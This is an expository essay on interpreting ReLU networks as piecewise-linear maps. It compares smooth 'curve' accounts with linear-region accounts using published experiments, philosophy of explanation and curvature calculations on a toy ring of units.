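The standard mathematics comes from *Mad Max*, in which Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) treat a network as an affine spline, a continuous function assembled from affine pieces. Fitting such a spline directly means choosing the slopes of the pieces and the positions of the joins at the same time. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) describe this as combinatorially complex even with one input variable, and see no clear way to extend it to two. A ReLU network avoids the problem because each unit outputs the larger of two affine functions, zero and w·x + b, so the join lies wherever the two are equal and its position doesn't have to be chosen separately. Balestriero and Baraniuk call the maximum of several affine functions, such as a unit's output, a max-affine spline. Every max-affine spline is convex, but they prove that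 two or more layers in sequence can approximate nonconvex functions.

For an input x in region r, the whole network computes

f(x) = A_r x + b_r.

The activation pattern determines r, and therefore the matrix A_r and the vector b_r. In the ring of eight units, b_r is zero, and each row of A_r is the corresponding unit's vector if that unit is active and zeros otherwise. The table shows A₁ and A₂, the matrices for the sectors from 0° to 45° and from 45° to 90°, respectively.

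| Unit | Row of A₁ | Row of A₂ | A₂ − A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 45° | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, 0.707) | (0, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 135° | (0, 0) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (−0.707, 0.707) |
| 180° | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 225° | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 315° | (0.707, −0.707) | (0, 0) | (−0.707, 0.707) |

In an image classifier, each row of A_r has one entry per pixel. Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret these rows as templates, one for each class. The network's score for a class is the dot product of the image with that class's template, plus a constant, and the activation pattern determines which set of templates the network uses. Sattelberg and colleagues plotted such templates for four networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The templates of a network with one hidden layer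 looked like idealised digits, but those of ResNet-152, a much deeper network, were hard to interpret, even though the local map is exact.

The maps of neighbouring regions cannot differ in arbitrary ways. Because the network is continuous, two neighbours must give the same output everywhere on the wall between them, so they can differ only in how they respond to movement across it. In symbols,

A_s − A_r = v nᵀ,

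where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the wall and v has one entry per output. In the ring, the wall between the two sectors in the table lies at 45°, so n is (−0.707, 0.707). The entries of v are 1 for the units at 135° and 315° and 0 for the others. Balestriero and colleagues call the maps "highly coupled" and note that a network can represent far fewer functions than a set of unrelated maps could. This makes the piecewise account less unwieldy than a count of regions suggests, since each map fixes most of its neighbours' contents.

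The weights also determine where a classifier's decision changes. *SplineCam* (2023) presents an exact method for computing the regions in a flat, two-dimensional slice of a network's input space. Balestriero and colleagues show a slice from a five-layer network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabbies in 64-by-64-pixel images. The intricate border between the two classes is a single hyperplane from the last layer, folded many times by the four layers before it. The angle of each fold can be calculated from the weights, although the formula becomes unwieldy beyond two layers. The octagon in the ring is a much simpler example, a single boundary that turns 45° at each of eight folds.

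### Testing the polytope lens

Every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. This is the most obvious objection to using the regions to explain what a network does. The piecewise-linear description is exact, but that doesn't answer the objection, because it is equally exact for a random network. The useful evidence is about where training puts the boundaries between regions and whether those positions correspond to anything the network has learned.

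Black and colleagues, at the AI company Conjecture, looked for such evidence in InceptionV1 and GPT-2. They were responding to a problem with the common view that a feature is a direction in activation space. On that view, lengthening an activation vector should strengthen the feature without changing what it represents. In InceptionV1, however, scaling up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar changed the predicted class to cheetah. The view therefore needs a limit on how far each direction remains valid, and Black and colleagues proposed that linear regions set that limit. They treated a feature as a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and made three predictions about such groups.

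If nearby regions have similar meanings, then grouping inputs by activation pattern should produce groups that make sense. Black and colleagues tested this on GPT2-small with text from the Pile, a large public collection. They recorded which units in one or more layers were on for each token, counted the units whose states differed between each pair of tokens (the Hamming distance), and clustered the tokens with HDBSCAN, a standard algorithm. Clusters in early layers contained fragments such as "http" and "https", while those in later layers contained references to figures and tables, decimal points in numbers, expressions for spans of time, and synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials. The researchers also clustered the ordinary activations of both models and report that most of these clusters had a single meaning.

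Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that the patterns alone were enough, since a pattern records only whether each unit is on. They explain that every on or off state is a linear inequality, and thousands of inequalities together confine the activation to a small region. In the ring, eight inequalities determine the angle of x to within 45° but don't constrain its length, because none of the boundaries depends on length.

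This is weak evidence for the prediction. The clusters were judged meaningful by reading examples, and a random network might do fairly well too, since inputs that lie close together share most of their activation pattern whatever the weights are. Clustering also assigns each activation to a single group, so it can't separate features that may be present at once. Lee Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, acknowledged this in the discussion after the paper was published online. He suggested looking for directions among the activation patterns instead, but expected them to interact, so adding them would not always work.

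A related test went against the strongest version of the idea, that meaning depends mainly on the region. Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a fixed number of parts, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT2-small. These directions cross many region boundaries, so on this view each should have had unrelated meanings at different strengths. Most had one meaning. They accept that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer, which implies that the maps in those regions are similar in the respects that matter for meaning.

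The second prediction was that a trained network has more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For pairs of images, Black and colleagues took the activations at a layer of InceptionV1 and counted the units from that layer to the output that were in different states for the two images. They divided this count by the straight-line distance between the two activations, because images of different classes tend to lie further apart. In the trained network, the resulting density was lower for pairs from the same class (Welch's t = −14.7, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The difference was small, but it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not have a lower density within classes.

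This is the best answer to the objection that every ReLU network has regions, because the random network had regions without the pattern. The tiny p-value shows that the difference is real but does not show how large it is. The control may also be weaker than it looks. In another experiment, Black and colleagues found that their untrained InceptionV1 gave nearly the same output for different inputs, possibly because of a quirk in their version of the model. If this also affected the boundary count, the comparison was with a network that barely distinguished its inputs.

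They also moved gradually from one image's activations to another's at an early layer and estimated the density at each step from 150 random points nearby. The density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most often, although they call this trend relatively weak.

**Scaling an activation.** The third prediction is that, as an activation vector grows or shrinks, the predicted class should change where the vector crosses many boundaries. Black and colleagues scaled the activations for two images at an early layer of InceptionV1 and recorded the boundary density and class scores. The density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation. It fell beyond the original activation, but the predicted class kept changing. The peak also appeared when they replaced the image activations with random noise, but not in the untrained network. Training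 therefore produces a shell of boundaries around the origin, but the shell isn't specific to real images. Black and colleagues count this as partial support and conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

The formula for a single region explains why the prediction failed at larger scales. If we multiply an activation x by a factor t and stay in region r, the class scores are t A_r x + b_r. As t grows, the first term outweighs the constant, and one class can overtake another. The network's decision can therefore change within a linear region, without any unit switching.

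The ring is an extreme case because all its boundaries pass through the origin, so scaling x never moves it across one. Sharkey noted that, in general, in such a network "polytopes will essentially be directions". This matters for language models because they rescale their activations before each layer, removing most of the information about length. Sharkey agreed that the rescaling might favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions, but argued that the layers are still nonlinear and that explanations probably have to account for this.

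Black and colleagues propose soft polytopes for GELU networks such as GPT-2. The idea comes from work by Balestriero and Baraniuk, which replaces each 0 or 1 in the activation pattern with a probability. The map at a given input is then an average of the maps for the different on-off combinations, weighted by those probabilities. For a unit whose weighted sum is z, GELU returns z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. That probability is the weight on the "on" map, and it is 0.69 at z = 0.5 and 0.999 at z = 3.

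This reproduces the unit's output at each point, but the weights change with every input, so the piecewise account loses much of the appeal it has for ReLU networks. In practice, the GPT-2 experiments used ordinary binary patterns, which are best seen as a convenient summary of the activations. Black and colleagues also leave open how to extend the approach to attention, which multiplies activations from different positions in the text.

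They say "we're not sure" whether the benefits of using regions outweigh the drawbacks. Regions account for nonlinearity, but they replace features that are valid everywhere with features that are valid only locally.

### How many regions, and how they adjoin

Even a small network has too many regions to list by hand. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, enumerated every region of networks trained to separate three clusters of random points. The table gives their averages for networks with five inputs and 16 units per layer.

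| Hidden layers | Regions | Average neighbours per region | Estimated greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 9.02 | 23 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 9.61 | 43 |
| 3 | 1,780,000 | 9.78 | 57 |
| 4 | 5,030,000 | 9.80 | 71 |

The greatest distance is the number of boundaries crossed on the shortest route between the two regions farthest apart. Each estimate is the midpoint between an upper and a lower bound, and at least one estimate is too high. In a network with one hidden layer of 16 units, a straight line crosses each unit's boundary at most once, so no two regions can be more than 16 crossings apart.

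The more useful results describe how the regions fit together. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the network's width or depth. They also prove an upper limit on the greatest distance between two regions, and this limit does not depend on the number of inputs. For example, the 37 regions formed by eight random lines in the plane share 64 sides, an average of 3.46 neighbours per region, just under the limit of 4. Each sector of the ring has two neighbours.

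Together, these results make it practical to explore regions locally. The algorithm that Gaines and Bi use starts from one activation pattern and constructs an inequality for each unit. It then solves a small optimisation problem for each inequality to check whether that inequality defines part of the region's boundary. If it does, flipping the corresponding unit gives the activation pattern of the neighbouring region.

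An analyst studying a curve needs to consider only the regions it crosses. Sattelberg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the number of regions along a line through an untrained network's input space grows roughly in proportion to the number of units. A piecewise explanation of one curved feature might therefore involve dozens or hundreds of regions, rather than the millions in the table.

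Training data also occupies regions that differ from the rest. Gaines and Bi trained networks to predict Californian house prices and to classify MNIST digits and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They examined the regions of the whole network for house prices, but only those of the last few layers for the two image tasks. In the house-price and CIFAR-10 networks, they stopped the unfinished search at eight million regions and added any others that contained one of 10,000 sampled training points. In all three networks, the regions that contained data tended to have more than 2d neighbours.

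In the two classifiers, regions containing data were also more likely than others to extend to infinity, while in the house-price network they were less likely to. Gaines and Bi suggest that classifiers concentrate their boundaries in the gaps between classes and leave the data in the outer regions. This would fit the higher density Black and colleagues found between classes, although neither study tests the explanation directly. The tendency of data to lie in regions with more neighbours remains unexplained.

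Gaines and Bi also criticise the Hamming distance as a measure of separation. A boundary from a later layer can bend back on itself, so a path may have to cross it twice. The unit that produces the boundary then ends in the state it started in, and the Hamming distance counts neither crossing. They recommend counting the steps from region to neighbouring region instead. The count of boundaries between pairs of images in InceptionV1 has the same limitation, because it compared only the activation patterns of the two images.

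### When two regions count as one

On MNIST, Sattelberg and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of images shared a linear region with another image, even in simple networks. Even a list of only the regions that contain data would therefore be nearly as long as the dataset, so a usable piecewise-linear description has to group regions.

Grouping requires a measure of how much two maps differ. Black and colleagues argue that neighbouring regions usually have similar maps because they differ in the state of just one unit. They suggest measuring the difference with the Frobenius norm of A_s − A_r, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two neighbours, this equals the length of v in the formula above. Sharkey pointed out that this length has no upper limit, because the unit that switches may have arbitrarily large weights. Neighbouring regions can therefore have very different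 maps, and counting switched units can be misleading.

In the ring example, the result also depends on which output we measure. For the eight-number code, neighbouring sectors are 1.41 apart and opposite sectors 2.83. For the readout that returns 2x, every distance is zero, so all eight sectors belong in one group. For the plain sum of the outputs, neighbouring maps differ by 2 and each map has a length of 2.61, so every sector remains separate. With 32 units, neighbouring maps still differ by 2 but each has a length of 10.2, so merging a few neighbouring sectors would do little harm.

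Sattelberg and colleagues tested grouping on their four MNIST networks. They computed the affine map at every training image and, for each of the ten outputs, grouped the maps with k-means clustering. They then replaced the map at each test image with the average map of the closest group. The table shows the resulting test accuracy.

| Groups per output | One hidden layer | Small convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
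|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 89.8% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |

In Inception-v3, nearly every image has its own region. A single average map does no better than guessing, but ten maps per output recover most of the accuracy, so most of the differences between regions must matter little for choosing the digit. ResNet-152 is much harder to compress. With 10,000 groups, it still makes nearly six times as many errors as the original network.

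These figures probably make the regions look simpler than they are. To choose a group for a test image, the method first runs the image through the original network and computes its exact map. The choice of group may already reveal much of the answer, for instance if the ten groups for Inception-v3 correspond roughly to the ten digits. The clustering shows that the maps fall into a few types, but not how the network selects one. Sattelberg and colleagues add that MNIST is a nearly linear problem, so other datasets may give less favourable results.

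They also found regular relationships between the maps of different networks. For each output, they fitted one matrix to convert one network's maps into another's. Maps converted from the network with one hidden layer to the convolutional network classified 95.4% of test images correctly, and those converted from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 classified 98.4%. Some similarity was expected because the networks learned the same task, but the result suggests that it is worth looking for rules that relate many maps at once.

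### The ring as a summary of its regions

On the piecewise account, a curve summarises a list of regions, and does so well only if their maps vary in a regular way. The ring's maps do. If we rotate each row of A₁ by 45° and assign it to the next unit around the ring, we get A₂, and repeating the step produces all eight maps. One matrix and one rule can therefore replace the whole table. The rule also justifies describing the layer as holding a point on a circle, since anything true of one sector is true of the others after a rotation.

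A plot that looks like a smooth loop doesn't establish such a rule. Suppose we multiply the weights of the 45° unit by 1.5 and leave the readout that used to return 2x unchanged. As x moves round the unit circle, the readout traces half a circle of radius 2 joined to half an ellipse that bulges out to 2.5. The two halves meet without a corner, so an analyst might easily mistake the result for a slightly noisy circle. Checking the map in each sector would show that four neighbouring sectors still return 2x and the other four share a different map, with the change at the two places where the 45° unit switches.

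Trained networks won't necessarily be as regular as the ring. Sattelberg and colleagues observed that their disc-separating networks did not naturally use the problem's rotational symmetry. In *Neural Polytopes*, Hashimoto, Naito and Naito found that simple ReLU networks approximate a sphere with polytopes whose type depends on the number of units and layers. An analyst therefore has to check how evenly the flat pieces are arranged in each network.

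The check is feasible because a curve crosses relatively few regions. We can follow it from one region to the next, write down the map from each region to the readout of interest, and test whether a simple rule predicts each map from its position on the curve. The error of that rule measures how much the smooth account leaves out. The polytope-lens experiments compared clusters, classes and scales, but none followed a feature manifold through its regions.

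## The case for using both, and the tests that separate the accounts

The rule that turns one sector's map into the next is part of both accounts, since it generates the list of regions and justifies the circle. A third position therefore holds that the curve and the pieces are mathematically compatible, and that the better explanation depends on what we want to explain and how much error we accept. Gurnee and colleagues take a similar view of the counting curve and its dictionary features, calling them dual lenses.

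This position is stated so generally that it is hard to disagree with, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Philosophers have argued for decades about when a coarse description explains more than a detailed one, and their arguments help make the position more specific.

### A square peg and a pigeon

The best-known example comes from Putnam's *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975). A board has a round hole one inch in diameter and a square hole one inch on each side. A 15/16-inch cube goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why: the cube is narrower than the square hole, but its faces measure 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole. We could in principle deduce the same result from a description of every particle in the cube and the board. Putnam considers this deduction either no explanation or a "terrible" one, because it buries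 the relevant facts under irrelevant detail. He holds that a more general explanation is objectively better.

The ring's first readout fits this argument well. With 32 units instead of eight, it would return 8x instead of 2x, and the table would need 32 rows. The output would be the same circle, only larger, so an explanation in terms of the angle covers both networks.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, objects that excessive detail is not necessarily irrelevant. The peg's particles affect which hole it fits, even if nobody wants that much detail, whereas its colour has no effect. Scientists look for depth as well as breadth, and Sober considers which to prefer a matter of taste. He also gives an example where the detail matters, in which cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other. Knowing which one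 a smoker inhaled then changes the probability of cancer. Similarly, knowing only that x is on the unit circle leaves an uncertainty of 8.2% in the sum of the ring's outputs, and knowing the sector's map removes it.

An earlier reply, by Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism* (1974), suggests another use for the detailed account. Two theories at different levels may disagree slightly, and the lower-level theory can then correct the higher-level one and explain why it works as well as it does. For example, Newton's laws yield an approximation to Kepler's laws when the central mass is much larger than the others and all the masses are far apart. The linear regions do the same for the ring. They show that with an even number n of evenly spaced units (at least four), the sum varies round the unit circle by

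1/cos(π/n) − 1,

which agrees with the earlier figures for eight and 32 units. Someone who knew only the circle could measure this error, but couldn't predict how it would shrink.

In 1992, Stephen Yablo proposed a criterion called proportionality for how much detail a cause should contain. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and no others. When she pecks at a scarlet target, Yablo says its red colour caused the peck and its scarlet colour did not, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. A cause should contain no more detail than the effect depends on, but it shouldn't contain too little either, so "the target was coloured" would also be wrong.

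In the first readout, the direction of the output depends on the angle of x. Specifying the sector as well makes no difference, since the next sector has the same map. In the second readout, even the angle is more detail than we need, because the sum depends only on how far x is from the middle of its sector. Angles of 10°, 35°, 55°, 80° and twelve others all give 2.551. The proportional cause is this distance, which we can't define without mentioning the sectors. Proportionality therefore favours the curve for the first readout and the pieces for the second, although both use the same code.

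*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that proportionality counts against lossy compression, in which we accept a coarser description that loses some information about the effect. Applied strictly, the criterion would reject "the sum is constant" even for a ring of 32 units, where the error is half a percent. This is a serious limitation, because most useful summaries lose some information.

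One solution is to describe the effect more coarsely. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* explains the criterion in terms of how fully a causal claim captures the dependencies relevant to a specified effect. If the effect is "the sum exceeds 2", it occurs everywhere on the unit circle and the sectors no longer matter. But then the choice of effect largely determines which account better meets the criterion.

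### Intervening and then summarising

Causal abstraction is a formal way to compare two models of the same system, one detailed and one simple. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines an exact version and notes that most real mappings between levels are only approximately correct. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the definition to allow for error.

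Their main example is El Niño, a climate pattern in the equatorial Pacific. The detailed model contains maps of wind speed and sea surface temperature, and the simple model has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature. Suppose we change the wind map. We can run the detailed model and summarise the resulting temperature map, or we can summarise the changed wind map and run the simple model. If both routes always give the same answer, the simple model is an exact abstraction. Otherwise, its error is the largest difference between them:

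error = max over i of d(τ(L(i)), H(ω(i))).

Here i is an intervention on the detailed model L, and H is the simple model. The function τ summarises a detailed state, ω translates the intervention into the simple model's terms, and d measures the difference between the two models' results. The full definition also takes the maximum over background conditions. If the error is at most α, the simple model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α.

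For the ring, the detailed model consists of the eight outputs and a readout. The simple model has one variable, the angle φ, and a rule for predicting the readout from it. To intervene, we replace the current code with the code for the point at angle φ on the unit circle. With the first readout, the detailed model returns 2(cos φ, sin φ), as the simple model predicts, so the error is zero.

For the second readout, the smooth account predicts a constant value. The best constant is 2.514, halfway between the smallest and largest sums, and its maximum error is 0.099. The circle is therefore an approximate abstraction at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05.

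Beckers and colleagues also define versions that use the average error or the probability that the error exceeds a threshold. If every angle is equally likely, the constant is wrong by 0.061 on average, and by more than 0.05 on 63% of the circle. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d to the user because researchers care about different outcomes. In one of their examples, one researcher ignores errors about gender and another ignores errors about height.

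The second readout's error comes from predicting a constant, not from using the angle as the variable. On the unit circle, the angle determines x and therefore the sum, which equals 2.613 cos δ, where δ is the angle between x and the middle of its sector. A simple model with this rule has no error. The rule still has a corner every 45°, so it draws on both accounts, taking its coordinate from the smooth account and its maps from the piecewise one.

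The result also depends on which interventions we allow. Setting the 45° unit to zero and leaving the other seven alone doesn't set the angle to any value, so the simple model has no matching intervention and the definition excludes it. We can still work out the effect from the table. In the four sectors where the unit was on, the first readout shrinks along the 45° direction, so x = (1, 0) now gives (1.5, −0.5) instead of (2, 0). The other four sectors don't change.

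There can be good reasons to exclude an intervention. Beckers and colleagues observe that when we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get the right average. They suggest weighting each way of carrying out an intervention by its likelihood. But researchers often switch off single units to learn what each one does, and excluding such experiments would favour the curve from the start.

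### What makes an explanation simple

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies ideas from the philosophy of science to mechanistic interpretability, the search for causal explanations of what happens inside neural networks. It begins with two studies of the same algorithmic task whose explanations both appeared valid but contradicted each other. A curve and a list of regions don't have to contradict each other. Both are true of the ring's first readout, so the question there is which is the better explanation.

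Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For choosing between explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on observations that were unavailable when it was proposed.

They distinguish three measures of simplicity, which give quite different results for the ring. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, so one circle is simpler than eight regions. Conciseness is the length of the description in bits, and the table as written is much longer than "a point on a circle". Complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. The rotation rule generates the whole table, so a program for the table is hardly longer than one for the circle.

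Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that, under parsimony, a very complicated entity counts the same as a very simple one. They report that measuring sparse autoencoders by description length, instead of by the number of active features, avoided some unwanted splitting of features. They consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data. Suppose an analyst defends the constant radius by adding a separate correction for each of the ring's eight sectors. These free corrections could absorb almost any pattern of errors, so they explain little. The formula 2.613 cos δ makes the same predictions without them. If a smooth account of a trained network needs a new correction for every region, it is effectively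 a list of regions.

More accurate explanations are often less simple, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations that no rival beats on both accuracy and simplicity. One way to compare explanations is to turn each into a proof about the network's performance and measure the proof's length, as some work on modular addition does.

### Four tests

Saying "it depends on the question" could still be a way of avoiding the dispute. Supporters of curves can say that the question suited curves whenever a curve fits, and that it suited pieces whenever one doesn't. Sober's view that the choice is a matter of taste doesn't justify this, because it applies only once we have accepted both descriptions as true. While we are still deciding whether to accept a theory, he thinks its ability to unify the evidence counts in its favour.

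A trained ReLU network certainly has linear regions, but the curve is a conjecture about them. Sober points out that the alternative to "all these low-level states realise the same high-level property" is that at least one of them does not. The alternative to the smooth account is therefore that some regions do not fit the curve, and evidence can settle whether that is true.

Researchers can test the third position only if they specify the readout, the range of inputs, the measure of error and the tolerance before seeing the results. Four tests then have definite outcomes.

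One test is whether the measured curvature stays stable at finer scales. We sample the path at closer and closer points and measure the angle between successive steps. On a smooth curve, halving the spacing roughly halves the angle, so the angle per unit of length settles to a fixed curvature. At a kink, the angle stays about the same, so the angle per unit of length roughly doubles with each halving. Supporters of the smooth account expect a stable curvature down to the finest scale that matters to the readout, while supporters of the piecewise account expect the bend to concentrate at kinks well before the spacing gets that small.

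Another test compares the lengths of the smooth and piecewise descriptions at equal accuracy. We plot each description's length against its error, measuring length the same way for both and merging regions wherever a simple rule relates them. The smooth account predicts that a coordinate and a few parameters will reach the required accuracy with a shorter description. The piecewise account predicts that the smooth description will be no shorter once it includes the corrections needed to match the regions' accuracy. The third position predicts that the two lines cross, with the curve shorter at loose tolerances and the regions shorter at tight ones.

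The next test is whether region boundaries match changes in meaning or use. A long enough curve is likely to cross some boundaries anyway, so the test needs a control, such as randomly chosen points on the same curve or the boundaries of an untrained network. If the pieces are the better explanation, the readout should change more often at the trained boundaries than at the controls. If the curve is the better explanation, the boundaries should be unrelated to changes in the readout, and retraining the network from a different starting point should move them without changing what the network does.

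Finally, we can compare how well the accounts predict the effects of interventions and the pattern of errors. Supporters of the curve expect that moving an activation along it will change the output smoothly, by an amount they can calculate from the distance moved, and that errors will vary gradually with position. Supporters of the pieces expect the response to change at the boundaries between regions, and errors to repeat with the spacing of the regions. They also expect that switching off a unit will affect only the stretch where it was on. Both sides have to make their predictions before the experiment, because either account can be made to fit a known result.

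For the ring, direct calculation gives the following outcomes.

| Test | First readout (2x) | Second readout (sum of outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Bend at finer scales | Settles to the curvature of a circle of radius 2 | Slope jumps from −1 to +1 at each boundary at any scale |
| Shorter at equal accuracy | Tie, because eight identical maps merge into one | Curve if an error of 0.1 is acceptable, regions if the error must be zero |
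| Boundaries match changes in use | No, the map is the same on both sides | Yes, at all eight boundaries |
| Predicts interventions and failures | Both for moves round the circle, only the regions for switching off a unit | Regions, including errors that repeat every 45° |

The split between the columns supports the third position for the ring, but we chose both readouts ourselves. In a real network, training determines the readouts, and they could all resemble one column. If the same account did better on every test at every tolerance that affected the network's behaviour, the third position would be wrong about that network.

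## Estimating curvature from a piecewise-linear code

To find out whether a curve's measured curvature settles at finer scales, we need a way to measure it. Curvature is the rate at which a path changes direction per unit of length, so a circle of radius R has curvature 1/R everywhere. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, define it at each point by the circle that best matches the path there. If the path has velocity v and acceleration a, the curvature is

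κ = √[(v·v)(a·a) − (v·a)²] / (v·v)^(3/2).

The speed of travel along the path doesn't affect κ, but the scale of the activations does. Doubling every activation doubles the path's length and halves its curvature. The total angle the path turns through stays the same, so it is safer for comparing layers.

This is extrinsic curvature, which describes how a path bends in the space around it. Intrinsic curvature depends only on distances measured within a curve or surface, and it is zero for every curve because any curve can be straightened without stretching. Acosta, Sanborn and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature in Neural Manifolds*, prove this for rings and conclude that ring-shaped codes need an extrinsic measure. Scalar curvature, which many studies of surfaces report, is intrinsic, so it is the same for a circle and an octagon.

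### What differentiation misses

The formula for κ uses a second derivative. If the input follows a path x(t) inside linear region r, the layer's activations are A_r x(t) + b_r. Their second derivative is A_r x″(t), so, as in the ring, the network adds no bending of its own inside the region. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) finds that the extrinsic curvature of the surfaces it studies also "vanishes identically" when the activation function is piecewise linear.

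At the wall between regions r and s, the velocity jumps by

(A_s − A_r) x′(t) = v (n·x′(t)),

where n is perpendicular to the wall and v is the vector from the formula for neighbouring maps. The second derivative doesn't exist at this point. All the bending that the ReLUs cause is therefore at the kinks, where the formula for κ is undefined.

Automatic differentiation software usually gives no warning of this, because it uses the slope from one side of the kink. On the ring of eight units, it would report a curvature of 0.707 everywhere, which is correct for the arcs of radius √2 between the kinks but misses the eight kinks themselves. *Dextr* (2025) uses the curvature of a network's response to a circular input to measure expressivity in architecture search. In a ReLU network, differentiating that response would recover only the curvature of the input circle, as transformed by each region's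 map.

### Angles, circles and an octagon

Turning angles need no derivatives. We sample points along the path and let d₁ and d₂ be two successive steps between them. The turning angle is

φ = arccos[d₁·d₂ / (|d₁||d₂|)],

and dividing it (in radians) by the average length of the two steps gives an estimate of curvature. Adding up the angles gives the total turning. This is the most direct way to find kinks, but the curvature estimate depends on the spacing wherever the path has a corner.

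Menger curvature uses the circle that passes through three sampled points. If the points form a triangle of area S with sides a, b and c, the circle's curvature is

κ = 4S / (abc).

The formula works in any number of dimensions, because three points always lie in a plane. It is useful when the points are unevenly spaced. Its weakness is that it gives an answer for any three points, regardless of the path's shape between them.

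A regular octagon inscribed in the unit circle illustrates both methods. (The figures here and for the ring below come from direct calculation, not from a published source.) Three successive corners lie on the unit circle, so their Menger curvature is 1. Three points on the same edge give 0. A corner and the two points at distance s on either side of it give 0.765/s. That value is 1 when the two points are the neighbouring corners and 10 when they are a tenth of an edge away, and it grows without limit as s shrinks.

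The turning angles are much more stable. The octagon turns 45° at each of its eight corners, for a total of 360°, the same as the circle. Dividing this total by the octagon's perimeter gives an average curvature of 1.03, close to the circle's value of 1. An analyst can tell the two shapes apart by measuring how the turning is distributed, but not from the total alone.

### How far the ring's code turns

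The octagon's total turning matches the circle's because both are closed convex shapes in a plane. The ring's code lies in a space with one dimension per unit, where a closed path can turn much further. The difference is easy to see because the planar readout of that code is a perfect circle for any even number of units that is at least four.

When x moves round the unit circle at one radian per second, the code from n evenly spaced units, where n is a multiple of 4, moves at a constant speed of √n/2 away from the boundaries. If x is at angle θ, an active unit at angle θₖ has output cos(θ − θₖ), which changes at the rate −sin(θ − θₖ). Exactly one unit of each opposite pair is on, and the squares of the active units' rates add up to n/4. The speed is the square root of this sum.

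At a sector boundary, the unit 90° behind x has been falling at a rate of 1 and stops at zero. The unit 90° ahead begins to rise at a rate of 1. No other unit's rate jumps. The velocities just before and just after the boundary therefore share every component except these two, each of which is zero in one of the velocities. Their dot product is n/4 − 1. Dividing by the squared speed gives the cosine of the turning angle:

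cos φ = (n/4 − 1) / (n/4) = 1 − 4/n.

The table gives φ = arccos(1 − 4/n) for three rings. Its fourth column is the curvature that differentiation would report, 2/√n.

| Units | Turn at each kink | Total at all kinks | Curvature between kinks | Total turning of planar readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60° | 480° | 0.707 | 360° |
| 32 | 28.96° | 927° | 0.354 | 360° |
| 128 | 14.36° | 1,838° | 0.177 | 360° |

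The arcs between the kinks add another 360° in every ring. This 360° is the bend already present in the data. With eight units, the code turns 840° in total.

Adding units makes each kink gentler but increases the total angle. The jump in velocity has length √2 for any n, while the speed grows as √n. Each angle is therefore close to √(8/n) radians, and the n angles add up to about √(8n). Quadrupling the number of units roughly doubles this total, which has no upper limit. The curvature between kinks falls towards zero, however, so estimating curvature by differentiation would make wider rings look flatter.

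The code bends by 1,838° at its kinks in one space, but it does not bend at its kinks in the planar readout, because they cancel there.

### The limit of infinitely many units

We might expect an infinitely wide ring to have a smooth code, since every kink has shrunk to nothing. It doesn't. To see why, take the dot product of the codes for two points on the circle separated by an angle Δ and divide it by n. As n grows, the result approaches

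Q(Δ) = [(π − |Δ|) cos Δ + sin |Δ|] / (4π).

A function like this, which gives the similarity of two inputs as an infinitely wide layer represents them, is called a kernel. When the similarity depends only on the separation, derivatives of the kernel give the curvature. The squared speed is −Q″(0) and the squared acceleration is Q⁗(0), so the general formula of Poole and colleagues becomes

κ² = Q⁗(0) / Q″(0)².

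Dividing the dot products by n only rescales the code, so it can't make an infinite curvature finite. For the ReLU kernel, Q″(0) is −1/4, which agrees with the speed found above. The third derivative approaches 1/(2π) as Δ approaches zero from above and −1/(2π) from below, and this jump makes the fourth derivative diverge at zero. The infinitely wide code therefore has no finite curvature at any point, even though its direction is defined everywhere.

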